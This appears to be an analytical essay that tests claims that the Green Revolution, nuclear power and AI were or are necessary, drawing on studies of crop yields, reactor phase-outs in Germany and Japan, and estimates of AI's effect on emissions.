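The economists Gollin, Hansen and Wingender used differences in when breeders produced high-yielding varieties of each crop, rather than the forecasts. Scientists in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so high-yielding varieties of all three were ready by 1966. Similar varieties of barley followed in 1979, millet in 1982, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990.

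For each of 16 crops, Gollin and colleagues found the year in which an international research centre first released an improved variety. They then compared the crop's yields in 90 developing countries with those of crops that did not yet have one, and of nine minor crops, such as quinoa and buckwheat, that breeders had largely ignored. They compared crops within the same country and year, so that anything that helped all crops, such as a good monsoon or more tractors, would not distort the result. Before the release dates, yields in the two groups had moved together. Ten years after release, the average improved crop's yield had risen 9% relative to the others, and after forty years it had risen 75%. The gap kept widening because farmers switched to the new varieties gradually and breeders kept producing better ones.

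The next step was to turn gains for crops into gains for countries:

predicted gain = sum over all crops of (share of food output in 1961–64 × gain in yield)

If a country grew 60% wheat and 40% millet, and breeders raised wheat yields by 70% and millet yields by 10%, its predicted gain would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%, or 46%. A neighbour with the proportions reversed would gain 34%, and the difference would come only from the crops the two countries already grew. For the average real country, the predicted gain by 2010 was 44%, with land and labour held at their earlier levels. This figure includes the effect of the extra fertiliser that farmers gave the new varieties.

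Finally, Gollin and colleagues checked whether countries with large predicted gains also became richer. Before 1965, incomes in these countries grew at about the same pace as elsewhere, and they began to pull ahead about ten years later. Gollin and colleagues used the size of that lead to estimate what would have happened if the new varieties had come later or never.

| High-yielding varieties arrive | Food-crop yields in 2010 | Income per person in 2010 | Population in 2010 | Total income lost, 1965–2010 |
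|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years late | 15% lower | 17% lower | 223 million higher | $83 trillion |
| 25 years late | 33% lower | 36% lower | 554 million higher | $167 trillion |
| Never | 49% lower | 51% lower | 935 million higher | $209 trillion |

All the figures are for the developing world. The $83 trillion is about what the whole world now earns in a year, and far more than donors spent on breeding. It can easily be used to argue against slowing down any promising technology, including AI. The average loss per person in 2010 is $1,273, but that average is raised by countries such as South Korea and Chile, which have since grown fairly rich. In today's least developed countries, the loss is $392 per person.

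The estimate is imprecise. The standard error that Gollin and colleagues report for the effect on income implies a loss of between about 7% and 26% for a ten-year delay. The loss in 2010 also depends on whether the gains were still growing by then, because the calculation assumes that a delayed Green Revolution would have contributed in 2010 what the real one had contributed by 2000. If breeders had run out of improvements by 2000, a ten-year delay would not have lowered yields in 2010.

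The population column shows more people in the scenarios without the new crops, which may surprise anyone who has heard that those crops saved a billion lives. The crops did help keep people alive. In a country with half its workers in farming, a 1% rise in yields was associated with a fall of about 0.5% in adult mortality and about 1% in infant mortality. But births fell by more than deaths did. Gollin and colleagues suggest that better-off parents chose to have fewer children and educate them for longer, and they find some increase in schooling consistent with this. The 223 million figure is therefore the number of extra births minus the number of extra deaths in a poorer world. Slower population growth also left more workers per child, which accounts for about a fifth of the gain in income.

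State birth-control and sterilisation programmes may explain part of the fall in births. Cullather writes that they arrived together with the new seeds, and that in many countries people believed the seeds caused impotence. Gollin and colleagues adjusted for differences in population growth before 1965 and found a slightly larger effect, but that adjustment cannot account for campaigns that began alongside the seeds.

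Gollin and colleagues call the scenario in the last row of the table "somewhat implausible" and think it almost certainly overstates the benefit. By 2010 every country in the sample had some high-yielding varieties, so the data contain no country without them. The calculation also assumes that nothing would have replaced these varieties, whereas companies or national institutes might well have bred similar plants later.

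They prefer the ten-year delay, but they chose that figure rather than measuring it. The evidence on how long other breeders would have taken is mixed. India's whole rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, compared with more than 2,500 at the new institute in the Philippines, which suggests a long delay. But Easterbrook mentions that an institute in Hunan was pursuing dwarf rice at the same time, so China, at least, had its own route to the crop.

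### Stone's reading of the Indian figures

India is the usual example of a famine averted by the Green Revolution, but the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone doubts that the Green Revolution gave the country any extra food. In *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023), he agrees that wheat production grew faster after 1967, but says that growth in rice, maize and pulses slowed and that total grain output only returned to its earlier growth rate. He thinks the higher wheat price explains this better than the seeds do, because it made wheat more profitable and farmers planted more of it in place of other crops.

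He also disputes the usual account of why India had been short of grain. After independence, the government put heavy industry first and accepted surplus American wheat to keep food cheap for factory workers. The cheap imports discouraged Indian farmers from growing grain, and the government encouraged them to grow jute for export instead. The Green Revolution then replaced dependence on American wheat with dependence on fertiliser. Farmers used 8 kilograms of fertiliser for each tonne of food in 1965 and 44 kilograms in 1980.

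Stone has made a stronger claim about the slowdown elsewhere. *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019), which the campaign site GMWatch assembled from his writings, includes figures from his article in *The Geographical Journal*. In these figures, annual growth falls from 2.8% to 1.9% for total grain output and from 3.5% to 1.9% for rice. Over a decade, total grain output would grow by 32% at the earlier rate and 21% at the later one, so this finding is different from one of unchanged growth.

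Growth calculated from data like these depends heavily on where the periods begin and end. If a harvest is 100 in the last good year before a drought, 80 during the drought and 110 three years after it, growth is 38% measured from the drought but 10% measured from the last good year. The first Indian harvests of the new wheat came straight after the drought of 1965–67, so Borlaug's admirers can easily measure growth from the drought's low point. Stone is right to look at the longer trend.

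But Stone's conclusion that India would have grown the same amount of food anyway assumes that the old growth rate would have continued, which the trend alone does not show. That continued growth is a counterfactual nobody observed, just like the famine. By his own account, rice growth slowed both in yield and in the area planted, and a country can't add new fields for ever. If easily cultivated land was running out, growth might have fallen further without the new varieties, and holding it at 1.9% would have been an achievement.

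His point about other crops raises a problem for Gollin and colleagues. They measure how far improved crops pulled ahead of the rest, and that gap also widens if the rest fall behind because farmers have moved their fertiliser and best fields to wheat. Their results for whole countries partly answer this. If wheat had gained only at the expense of other crops, average yields would have risen by less than predicted, but they rose by about 1.7% for every 1% predicted. A price rise in India is also unlikely to explain a pattern that recurs across 16 crops, 90 countries and several decades, although it could still explain much of what happened to Indian wheat.

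### Was a famine on its way?

In a 2019 post, Stone puts the number of lives saved at "like zero". He argues that the new wheat spread in India only after the drought had ended, and that if two years of drought had not caused mass starvation, it is hard to see who would have starved once the rains returned.

Roger Pielke and Björn-Ola Linnér made a similar case in the journal *Minerva* in 2019, calling averted famine a "political myth", meaning a story about cause and effect that shapes policy whether or not the evidence supports it. In *The Global Population Crisis that Never Was*, Pielke (2025) traces the story to Washington. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson wanted Congress to pay for food aid to India, mainly for Cold War reasons, and began to speak of a world food crisis. Indian officials, who feared a panic, said there was no famine. When Johnson met the prime minister, Indira Gandhi,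 in March 1966, the two governments agreed on an account that would suit both audiences. The Indian side proposed presenting 1966 as "the year in which famine was averted", well before farmers had harvested much of Borlaug's wheat.

The monsoon did fail in both 1965 and 1966, the first failures in consecutive years since 1904–05. India still avoided a massive famine. Pielke attributes this mainly to Indian farmers, who were growing more food than before, and to better distribution. In an excerpt from the *Minerva* article, Pielke also cites famine records going back to 1860, in which the 1960s stand out for extreme famine only in China, where the cause was political.

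Cullather reports that Central Intelligence Agency analysts at the time credited the weather for the record harvest of 1968, because they thought farmers had planted too little of the new wheat to explain it. They pointed out that China had recovered just as well without dwarf varieties, though the dwarf rice work in Hunan weakens that comparison. Cullather also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that famines have struck places with plenty of food because the victims could not afford it.

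Sen's finding weakens the link between harvests and famine but does not eliminate it. Larger harvests tend to make food cheaper, and Gollin and colleagues find some evidence that a crop's price fell after its first high-yielding variety came out. Hunger also kills people outside famines. In Bombay, after India had declared itself self-sufficient, a newspaper found signs of chronic malnutrition in 80% of the city's schoolchildren. If better yields reduced infant mortality as much as Gollin and colleagues estimate, the new crops saved a great many children whose deaths would not have been recorded as famine deaths. The new crops may therefore have saved a very large number of lives even if Stone is right that they averted close to zero famine deaths in India around 1970.

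Raghavan, in The Wire, takes the older view that the new wheat overcame looming food shortages. This is a much weaker claim than saying it prevented a famine. The large American shipments of the mid-1960s are good evidence of a shortage, even if Indian and American policy had helped to cause it.

### The same food from less land

An estimate about farmland in the study by Gollin and colleagues brings the two sides closer than either seems to have noticed. Borlaug always argued that higher yields would protect forests and grassland because the world could feed itself from existing fields. But higher yields could also lead people to clear more land by making farming more profitable.

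Easterbrook quotes a calculation by Paul Waggoner, of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, that high-yield farming saved India from ploughing another 100 million acres (40 million hectares). Such figures usually come from calculating how much land the same harvest would have needed at the old yields, which ignores how people would have adapted.

Gollin and colleagues instead studied land use and found that for every 1% of predicted gain in yields, farmers harvested food crops from an area 1.9% smaller than they otherwise would have. At that rate, a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have meant roughly a fifth more land under food crops in 2010. Not all of it would have been new fields, because the statistics count a field twice if it bears two crops a year.

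Because output is yield multiplied by area, it barely changes if yields rise by about 1.7% and area falls by 1.9%. On these estimates, then, the countries that gained most from the Green Revolution did not increase their total food production any faster than those that gained least. Stone says much the same about India, but concludes that the new varieties achieved little. In the data of Gollin and colleagues, the varieties achieved a great deal, because countries got their food from less land and with fewer workers. People left farming for better-paid work in factories and elsewhere, which raised incomes throughout the economy.

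The two sides are also discussing different places and times. Stone compares India shortly before 1967 with India shortly after. Pielke and Linnér ask whether a catastrophe was close in the 1960s. The $83 trillion is a total for most of the developing world over 45 years, during which breeders kept improving one crop after another. A sharp rise in yields in Mexico or Punjab can be invisible in wider averages. Easterbrook quotes Robert Kates, a former director of Brown University's World Hunger Program, who said that the 1960s do not stand out in a graph of world yields, and that the change was the spread of rising yields from the West to poorer countries. Borlaug warned in 1970 that the term "Green Revolution" was perhaps "premature, too optimistic, or too broad in scope".

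The drought of 1965–67 is the closest thing to a test of the famine forecasts, and it is strong evidence against the idea that hundreds of millions of people were about to die. But it tests the forecasts for only one decade. India, which then had fewer than 550 million people, got through the drought with the help of American grain. Nobody knows whether such shipments would have been enough twenty years later, with some 250 million more people to feed and yields no higher.

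The new varieties may therefore have been practically necessary for avoiding famine later, but no one has shown that they were, and the evidence for the 1970s suggests they were not. There is much stronger evidence that they raised incomes in 2010. The main harms missing from that calculation are environmental, such as the polluted water and soil that Stone describes in Punjab. This damage would have to be enormous to cancel the benefit, since even a ten-year delay would have reduced income per person in the least developed countries by nearly a fifth.

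## Nuclear power as a necessity for energy and climate

Supporters of nuclear power called it indispensable in the 1970s for replacing fossil fuels before they ran out, and more recently for ending their use. There is better evidence about the effects of doing without nuclear power than about doing without synthetic fertiliser or dwarf wheat. Germany and Japan switched off working reactors, and economists could study what happened next, whereas researchers estimating the effects of fertiliser or dwarf wheat have to imagine a world that never had them.

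### The forecasts for the year 2000

The price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and many officials concluded that cheap energy was over for good. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, Goodman and Krymm estimated that the world had enough fossil fuel for 140 to 1,400 years at the rate of use at the time, but only about 50 to 100 years if consumption grew by 4% a year. They called it "essential" to develop other sources, and called nuclear fission "by far the leading contender". Their article appeared in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects nuclear power. Another IAEA article of the period predicted that rising demand would "make necessary increased recourse to nuclear power" before 2000.

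The reactors of the day could not have solved this problem for long. Goodman and Krymm estimated that known low-cost uranium held four to eleven years' worth of world energy consumption. They were counting on poorer ores and on breeder reactors, which extract 10 to 60 times as much energy from ordinary uranium by turning it into fuel. Their main forecast for 2000 included 856 gigawatts (GW) of breeders outside the communist countries, at a time when a large reactor supplied about one gigawatt. In 2000, only a handful of breeders were running worldwide.

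Goodman and Krymm thought the most likely total capacity of all reactor types in 2000 was 3,600 GW. The US Atomic Energy Commission expected 2,450 to 3,950 GW. Even at the end of 2006, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007), the world had 370 GW, about a tenth of Goodman and Krymm's forecast.

Officials soon cut the forecasts. By about 1980, the IAEA expected 1,030 to 1,650 GW worldwide in 2000. For the United States alone, the Atomic Energy Commission's lowest forecast had been 850 GW, which its successor cut to 625 GW in 1975, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In 1979 the GAO, Congress's auditor, used 340 GW as its steady-growth case, assuming that the accident at Three Mile Island that year would have no lasting effect. The United States had about 100 GW at the end of the century.

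The largest error was overestimating demand. Goodman and Krymm expected their 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity to make up close to 40% of the world's generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total in 2000 was well under half that. The IAEA (1989) later explained that electricity use in industrial countries had grown more slowly than expected, so power companies had cancelled or postponed plants. Lower demand was therefore the most important alternative to the forecast reactors, and coal and gas supplied much of the electricity that was still needed.

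Goodman and Krymm estimated that nuclear fuel cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil, and that the saving would repay a reactor's higher construction cost within three or four years. On those figures, nearly every large new power station from 1980 should have been nuclear. They warned that finance, licensing and public opinion might prevent this, but they could not quantify these obstacles.

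### France, which did build

France built reactors on the scale the forecasters had imagined, and got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, calls the programme arguably the most successful in any industrialised country. He attributes its success to centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation, which kept construction times short. American companies had access to much the same technology, so the French example suggests that institutions were the main limit on nuclear power elsewhere.

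French reactors became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience, whereas most products become cheaper. Grubler calls this "negative learning" and estimates that the reactors built after 1990 cost about three and a half times as much per kilowatt as those of 1974, after inflation. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used construction costs that France's national audit office published in 2012, and found that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Builders got better at repeating the same design, but each move to a larger or newer one raised costs again. In both studies, the later reactors cost more than the early ones, even though France was the country best organised to build them.

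### The letter of 2013

Four prominent climate and energy scientists, James Hansen, Ken Caldeira, Kerry Emanuel and Tom Wigley, made the climate version of the claim most clearly in an open letter to environmentalists in November 2013. The Breakthrough Institute's *Top Climate Scientists Urge Support of Nuclear Power* quotes its main passages. The four conceded that it "may be theoretically possible" to stabilise the climate without nuclear power, but wrote that "in the real world there is no credible path" without a substantial role for it. In the terms used here, they claimed practical rather than strict necessity. They argued that wind and solar power could not grow fast enough to supply cheap and reliable electricity to a world whose energy demand would double by 2050.

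Many groups objected to the letter. E&E News' *Groups oppose top climate scientists' call to embrace nuclear power* (2014) lists anti-nuclear campaigners in Japan and religious organisations among those who signed a joint reply. In its *Response to an Open Letter on the Future of Nuclear Power*, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, complained that the letter ignored the alternative of energy efficiency, which it said had done more in forty years to meet America's growing energy needs than all new sources of supply combined.

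The history of the 1970s supports this objection to the demand forecast. But even an efficient refrigerator needs some electricity, and a country that wants to reach zero emissions has to generate that electricity cleanly.

The letter's claim about speed has turned out to be wrong. The world had 377 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 2024, hardly more than in 2006, according to Modern Power Systems' *IAEA raises nuclear growth projections*. World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* reports that new reactors added an average of 5.9 GW a year over the previous five years. Solar developers now install several hundred gigawatts a year. A gigawatt of panels produces only about a fifth as much electricity as a gigawatt of reactors, but solar power is still growing many times faster. *Development of nuclear power plants*, written when the world had 327 GW of reactors, put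 nuclear power's share of world electricity at 17%. By 2024 it was about 9%, while wind and solar together supplied about 15%.

The IAEA has begun to raise its forecasts of nuclear capacity again, partly because technology companies want more electricity. In 2025 it projected 561 to 992 GW for 2050. The 2026 edition raised the lower figure by 14% and the upper one by 5%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The upper figure is now about 1,040 GW, close to the low end of the agency's forecast for 2000, made around 1980.

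### Why the last part of a clean grid costs the most

The four scientists also said that renewables could not supply *reliable* power, and this claim has held up better. A grid can replace its first coal plants with wind and solar quite cheaply, because the remaining plants cover calm nights. Replacing those plants too is harder, because something else must then supply power on those nights.

Suppose a battery costs $110 for each kilowatt-hour it can store and lasts fifteen years. If it charges every day at noon and empties every evening, each kilowatt-hour of capacity delivers almost 5,500 kilowatt-hours over the battery's life, and storage adds about 2 cents to the cost of each. If an identical battery is kept for a dark, windless week that comes once a winter, each kilowatt-hour of capacity delivers only fifteen kilowatt-hours, and storage adds more than $7 to the cost of each. Building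 extra wind turbines and solar panels for that week is also expensive, because for most of the year nobody needs the electricity they produce.

*The Role of Firm Low-Carbon Electricity Resources in Deep Decarbonization* (Sepulveda, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) calls an electricity source *firm* if a grid can count on it in every season and for weeks at a time. Nuclear reactors qualify, but so do dams with large reservoirs, geothermal plants, plants that burn wood or biogas, and gas plants that capture their carbon dioxide. Batteries do not, because they run down within hours.

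The team used a computer model that finds the cheapest set of power plants that can meet demand every hour of a year within an emissions limit. They applied it to two regions, one resembling New England and one resembling Texas, which has better wind and sun. They tried nineteen combinations of future costs and seven emissions limits, from 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour down to zero (the US average in 2017 was 437). They ran each case twice, once with firm low-carbon plants allowed and once without them.

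When the limit was zero, firm plants made electricity 10 to 62% cheaper. In other words, excluding them raised costs by 11 to 105% in the southern region and 42 to 163% in the northern one. The savings were much less consistent at looser limits, but firm plants lowered costs in the vast majority of cases when the limit was below 50 grams, about a ninth of the 2017 average.

The northern region, where demand peaks at 34 GW, is an example of how the money is spent. With medium costs for every technology, a carbon-free grid with firm plants needed 48 GW of capacity, including 16 GW of wind and solar and 4 GW of batteries. Without firm plants, it needed 130 GW of wind and solar and 47 GW of batteries. Across all the carbon-free grids without firm plants, the wasted wind and solar power equalled 60 to 130% of annual demand.

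Sepulveda and colleagues also tested two common ways to lower the cost of a carbon-free grid without firm plants. They let customers shift up to a fifth of their demand by as much as six hours, and they joined the two regions with power lines that cost nothing and lost no electricity. Both helped, but even with the free lines, a grid without firm plants cost at least 35% more than one with them.

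These results come from a model, and some of its assumptions favour firm plants. It included onshore wind but not offshore wind, which matters in New England, and it left out cheap storage that lasts for days. The team acknowledge that such storage, if developed, could replace firm plants. They based their highest price for nuclear power, $7,000 per kilowatt, on two reactors then under construction in Georgia, which went further over budget before they opened in 2023 and 2024.

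### Does firm power have to be nuclear?

A grid without nuclear power was possible in all of these cases. Excluding every kind of firm plant made electricity more expensive, but the study did not report the cost of excluding only nuclear plants. Its detailed results suggest that this cost depends heavily on the price of solar panels and batteries.

The lowest prices in the study were $670 per kilowatt for solar panels and $110 per kilowatt-hour for four-hour batteries, against $1,800 and $440 in the conservative case. Both technologies have since become so much cheaper that the lowest prices are now the more realistic ones in most of the world. In the scenarios that combined these prices with expensive nuclear power, wind and sun supplied most of the electricity. Firm plants, such as ones burning biogas, stood idle for long periods and ran when the batteries were empty. A reactor is badly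 suited to this role because it costs a lot to build and little to run, so it needs to run nearly all the time to pay for itself. A biogas turbine costs less than $900 per kilowatt, and its expensive fuel matters little if it rarely runs.

Firm plants lowered the cost of a carbon-free grid even at the study's "very low" prices. But those prices make it much harder to argue that the plants have to be nuclear.

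Firm power was also central to a bitter dispute over whether the United States could run entirely on renewables. In 2015 Mark Jacobson of Stanford University and three colleagues published a simulation in which wind, water and sunlight met all the country's energy needs by the 2050s, at low cost and without nuclear power, biofuels or carbon capture. Two years later Christopher Clack and twenty co-authors, Caldeira among them, replied in the same journal that the simulation contained serious errors. Its hydroelectric dams at times delivered more than 1,000 GW, over ten times their actual capacity. Jacobson answered that he had assumed this deliberately, because operators could add turbines to existing dams and release the same amount of water in shorter bursts.

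Whoever was right about the turbines, the simulated grid relied on dams, stored heat and hydrogen to get through periods of little wind and sun. The critics argued that a wider mix of technologies would make the transition easier and cheaper, not that only reactors could cover those periods.

NorthBridge's *Deep Decarbonization Literature Review* (2021) found the same pattern in a larger set of studies. The studies agreed that very deep emissions cuts were technically and economically feasible, and that wind and solar would play a very large part. They differed on how much nuclear power, carbon capture and zero-carbon fuel to add.

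On this evidence, a carbon-free grid probably needs firm power, or storage that can replace it, to keep prices at a level voters will accept. Nuclear power is one option, and it may be necessary in practice in a cloudy, crowded country with few rivers and nowhere to store carbon dioxide. The case for the 2013 letter's broader claim, which was about the whole world, is weak. Keeping nuclear power available is still useful insurance in case the alternatives fail. Biomass competes with food for land, carbon capture has spread far more slowly than climate plans assumed, and good sites for dams are scarce.

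### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and shut its last three reactors in 2023. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) describes how Stephen Jarvis, Akshaya Jha and Olivier Deschenes estimated the cost of the 2011 closures. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict the hourly output of every German power plant from demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewables and the limits of the grid. They then used the model to predict what the same plants would have produced if the reactors had stayed open.

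Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The added air pollution cost Germans €3 to 8 billion a year, mainly through early deaths, and wholesale electricity prices rose. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its figure from an earlier version of the study, which valued the harm from pollution at $8.7 billion a year, near the top of the later range.

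One objection is that the phase-out pushed Germany to build wind and solar power faster, so keeping the reactors would have meant fewer renewables. Deschenes says the result holds even after allowing for this. A harder objection to answer is that the calculation puts a price on the pollution but not on the main benefits of closing reactors, which are a lower risk of accidents and less radioactive waste. Deschenes admits that these are difficult to measure. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

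As a third option, Germany could have closed its coal plants before its reactors. Most of the measured harm came from closing reactors first. Far fewer people would have died from the reactor closures if wind farms had replaced the reactors after the coal plants closed.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives much larger totals. It attributes 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide by March 2026 and an estimated 24,000 early deaths to the policy. That is about 1,600 deaths a year since 2011, compared with 1,100 in the economists' study. WePlanet calculated the deaths by multiplying extra coal burning by general health factors instead of modelling individual plants. The carbon figure may also overstate the effect on the climate. The European Union caps the total emissions of its power stations and factories, so some of the permits that German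 coal plants used would otherwise have gone to polluters elsewhere.

### What Japan's shutdown cost

Japan had 54 reactors when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Within fourteen months all of them had stopped, and power companies were importing fossil fuels to replace the roughly 30% of the country's electricity that the reactors had supplied. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) examined whether the higher electricity bills that followed caused deaths.

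Large differences between regions made it possible to estimate how households respond to electricity prices. Tokyo had relied on reactors for 28% of its electricity, and its household prices rose by 38% between January 2011 and December 2014. In the Chugoku region, where the share had been 3%, prices rose by 15%. Regulators had to approve each increase, so prices jumped on dates that had little to do with household demand at the time. In monthly data from 21 large cities, a 10% higher price reduced household consumption by about 3% two months later.

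Most homes in these cities use electric heating. Neidell and colleagues found that more people died in months with many hours below freezing, and the effect was stronger when electricity cost more. The extra deaths came mainly from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to aggravate. They attributed 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices. The 21 cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths.

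For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation, co-authored by the renewables advocate Jacobson, and a count of 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation. They conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. That conclusion depends on the national estimate, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation together. People outside the large cities may be older and more exposed to cold, which would raise the true national figure, but many in the north heat their homes with kerosene, which would lower it.

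Electricity prices also rose for other reasons. In Okinawa, which had no reactors, they rose 14%. World oil prices were high in 2012, and expensive fuel probably caused some of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to the shutdown.

This comparison is flawed because the shutdown could only prevent a future accident, not undo the one at Fukushima. Its benefit is therefore the harm from a future accident multiplied by the chance that the accident would have happened. Even if a repeat of Fukushima had been certain without the shutdown, preventing it would have saved about 1,360 lives, while the shutdown caused more than 4,500 deaths, if the national estimate is right. The shutdown would have saved more lives than it took only if it prevented a much worse accident. This calculation leaves out the abandoned land, the cost of cleaning it up and the people who lost their homes, but it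 also leaves out deaths from the air pollution of the fossil-fuel plants that replaced the reactors.

The government's campaign to save electricity during the shortage, which set targets for each region, may have done more damage than the prices. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with different targets and found that the campaigns significantly increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 early deaths a year, mostly among the elderly. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices in hot weather, but they had adjusted for the influence of such campaigns, so the two results are compatible. Even with every reactor closed, officials could have prevented some of the heat deaths by telling old people to keep their air conditioning on.

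Neither country strictly needed its reactors. Japan kept its electricity supply running without them, and Germany went on adding renewables. But abandoning a technology that isn't strictly necessary can still kill thousands of people. Whether a goal can be reached without the technology depends on what people can build over decades, while the harm from giving it up depends on what replaces it in the first few years. In Germany that was largely coal. Japan imported fuel, and people used less heating and air conditioning.

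Neidell and colleagues limit their conclusion to existing reactors, which are cheap to run. They point out that new ones are expensive, so the case for building them is a separate question. A country that decides against a new reactor loses whatever benefit it would have brought, but it does not suddenly have to replace electricity that people already depend on. In that respect, its decision is closer to a pause on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

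## Estimates of how far AI could cut global emissions

Nobody can yet measure AI's effect on global emissions the way economists measured the effects of closing German and Japanese reactors, which had been running for decades. The figures companies and politicians quote are forecasts of how much AI could cut emissions if people used it widely. The best-known forecasts range from 1.4 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year (billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). Three economists recently concluded that AI will instead add to emissions unless governments do much more to restrain them.

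### How much the world has to cut

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports every autumn on how far the world is from its climate targets. Global emissions came to 58.4 GtCO2e in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. On the best path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls back. That path requires emissions 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. Countries' current pledges, if all are kept, would cut emissions by 11 to 15%.

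Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints UNEP's summary, projects that even if countries keep their pledges, emissions in 2035 will be 16 GtCO2e too high for the best path and 6 GtCO2e too high to hold warming below 2°C. UNEP also reports that solar and wind power have grown faster since the 2015 Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that climate policies have had real effects. Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. Advanced AI can have contributed little to this progress, because most of it happened before such systems existed.

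Savings from AI cannot simply be subtracted from the 16 GtCO2e gap. If a government has promised to cut emissions by 30% and uses AI to run its power grid better, the saving may help it reach 30% but not exceed it. An estimate of AI's savings is therefore an upper limit on how much AI could help close the gap.

### Where "5 to 10% by 2030" came from

The figure that Brandt and Lesser gave in Fortune comes from a November 2023 report, *Accelerating Climate Action with AI*. In it, Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI might produce insights that would help cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. They cited a 2021 article by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) for the figure. BCG and Google wrote the report together, and BCG says that Google commissioned it.

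That article, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, by Degot, Duranton and colleagues, based the range on "our experience with clients". It multiplied the range by the 53 gigatonnes that the world was then emitting and got 2.6 to 5.3 gigatonnes, "if AI were applied to all emissions". It does not explain how many clients it included or how it arrived at an average, and it gives no date for the reduction. The 2023 report took the year 2030 from the article's next sentence, which is about the money companies could earn or save, and attached it to the emissions figure.

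Both client cases that Degot and colleagues describe fall below the range. A steelmaker cut its emissions by 3%, or about 230,000 tonnes a year. An oil and gas company cut its emissions by 1 to 1.5%, or 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes. Those figures imply total emissions of only about 350,000 tonnes, so they presumably cover a small part of the business. Degot and colleagues explain that the steelmaker was already efficient and had carried out only some of the possible measures, and they calculate that the whole steel industry could save 5 to 10%. That may be right, but it is a projection by consultants who sell such systems.

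Applying the range to all emissions is even harder to justify. A steelworks has thousands of sensors and a control room where software can adjust the process from minute to minute. Much of the world's greenhouse gas comes from sources that have neither, such as cattle, cleared forests, old boilers and family cars.

The 2023 report also defines AI broadly, as mathematical and computing techniques for analysing data. This includes the statistics that supermarkets use to decide what to restock. Even if the 5 to 10% estimate is correct, part of the reduction would come from methods that few people would call AI. The estimate leaves out breakthroughs such as new battery materials.

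Dannouni and colleagues also cite two other estimates. Microsoft and the accountancy firm PwC calculated that AI could cut global emissions by up to 4%, and executives surveyed by the consultancy Capgemini expected a cut of 15.9% within three to five years. For comparison, Google's *Accelerating climate action with AI* estimates that fuel-saving routes in Google Maps prevented more than 2.4 million tonnes of emissions in roughly their first two years. The low end of the BCG range is about 2,000 times the average yearly saving from those routes.

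### The International Energy Agency's 1.4 billion tonnes

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a more careful estimate in April 2025. Its *AI and climate change* says AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings widely adopt existing AI applications. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency as comparing this cut to around 5% of energy-related emissions that year.

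The agency's estimate is easier to check than BCG's because it gives examples of specific measures. Better control of heating and air conditioning can save around 10% of the energy in buildings that have management systems. Software that improves routes or driving cuts vehicles' fuel use by 5 to 10%, and a better fuel mix can raise a cement works' efficiency by more than 2%. Like BCG, the agency left out breakthroughs.

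A saving of 1.4 Gt is at most 9% of the 16 GtCO2e gap, or 23% of the smaller gap. The agency does not predict even this saving. It found "no momentum" that could ensure wide adoption, and warned that the total effect in 2035 could be "marginal". It blames poor access to data, missing digital equipment and skills, regulation, security rules and cultural resistance.

That list does not include a shortage of good enough AI. More capable systems could still ease some of these obstacles. For example, a general-purpose model might make up for a lack of skilled staff by setting up a factory's control software. Other obstacles, such as power companies' unwillingness to share data, would remain even with more capable models.

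A year later, IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that the energy sector was still not taking full advantage of AI. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the agency's findings that policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand, and that only 10% of electricity consumption falls under policies that open up electricity data. It also gives the agency's new estimate that existing applications could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, around 3% of the energy that reaches final users. Because this estimate measures energy rather than carbon dioxide, it does not show whether AI's potential to cut emissions has risen or fallen.

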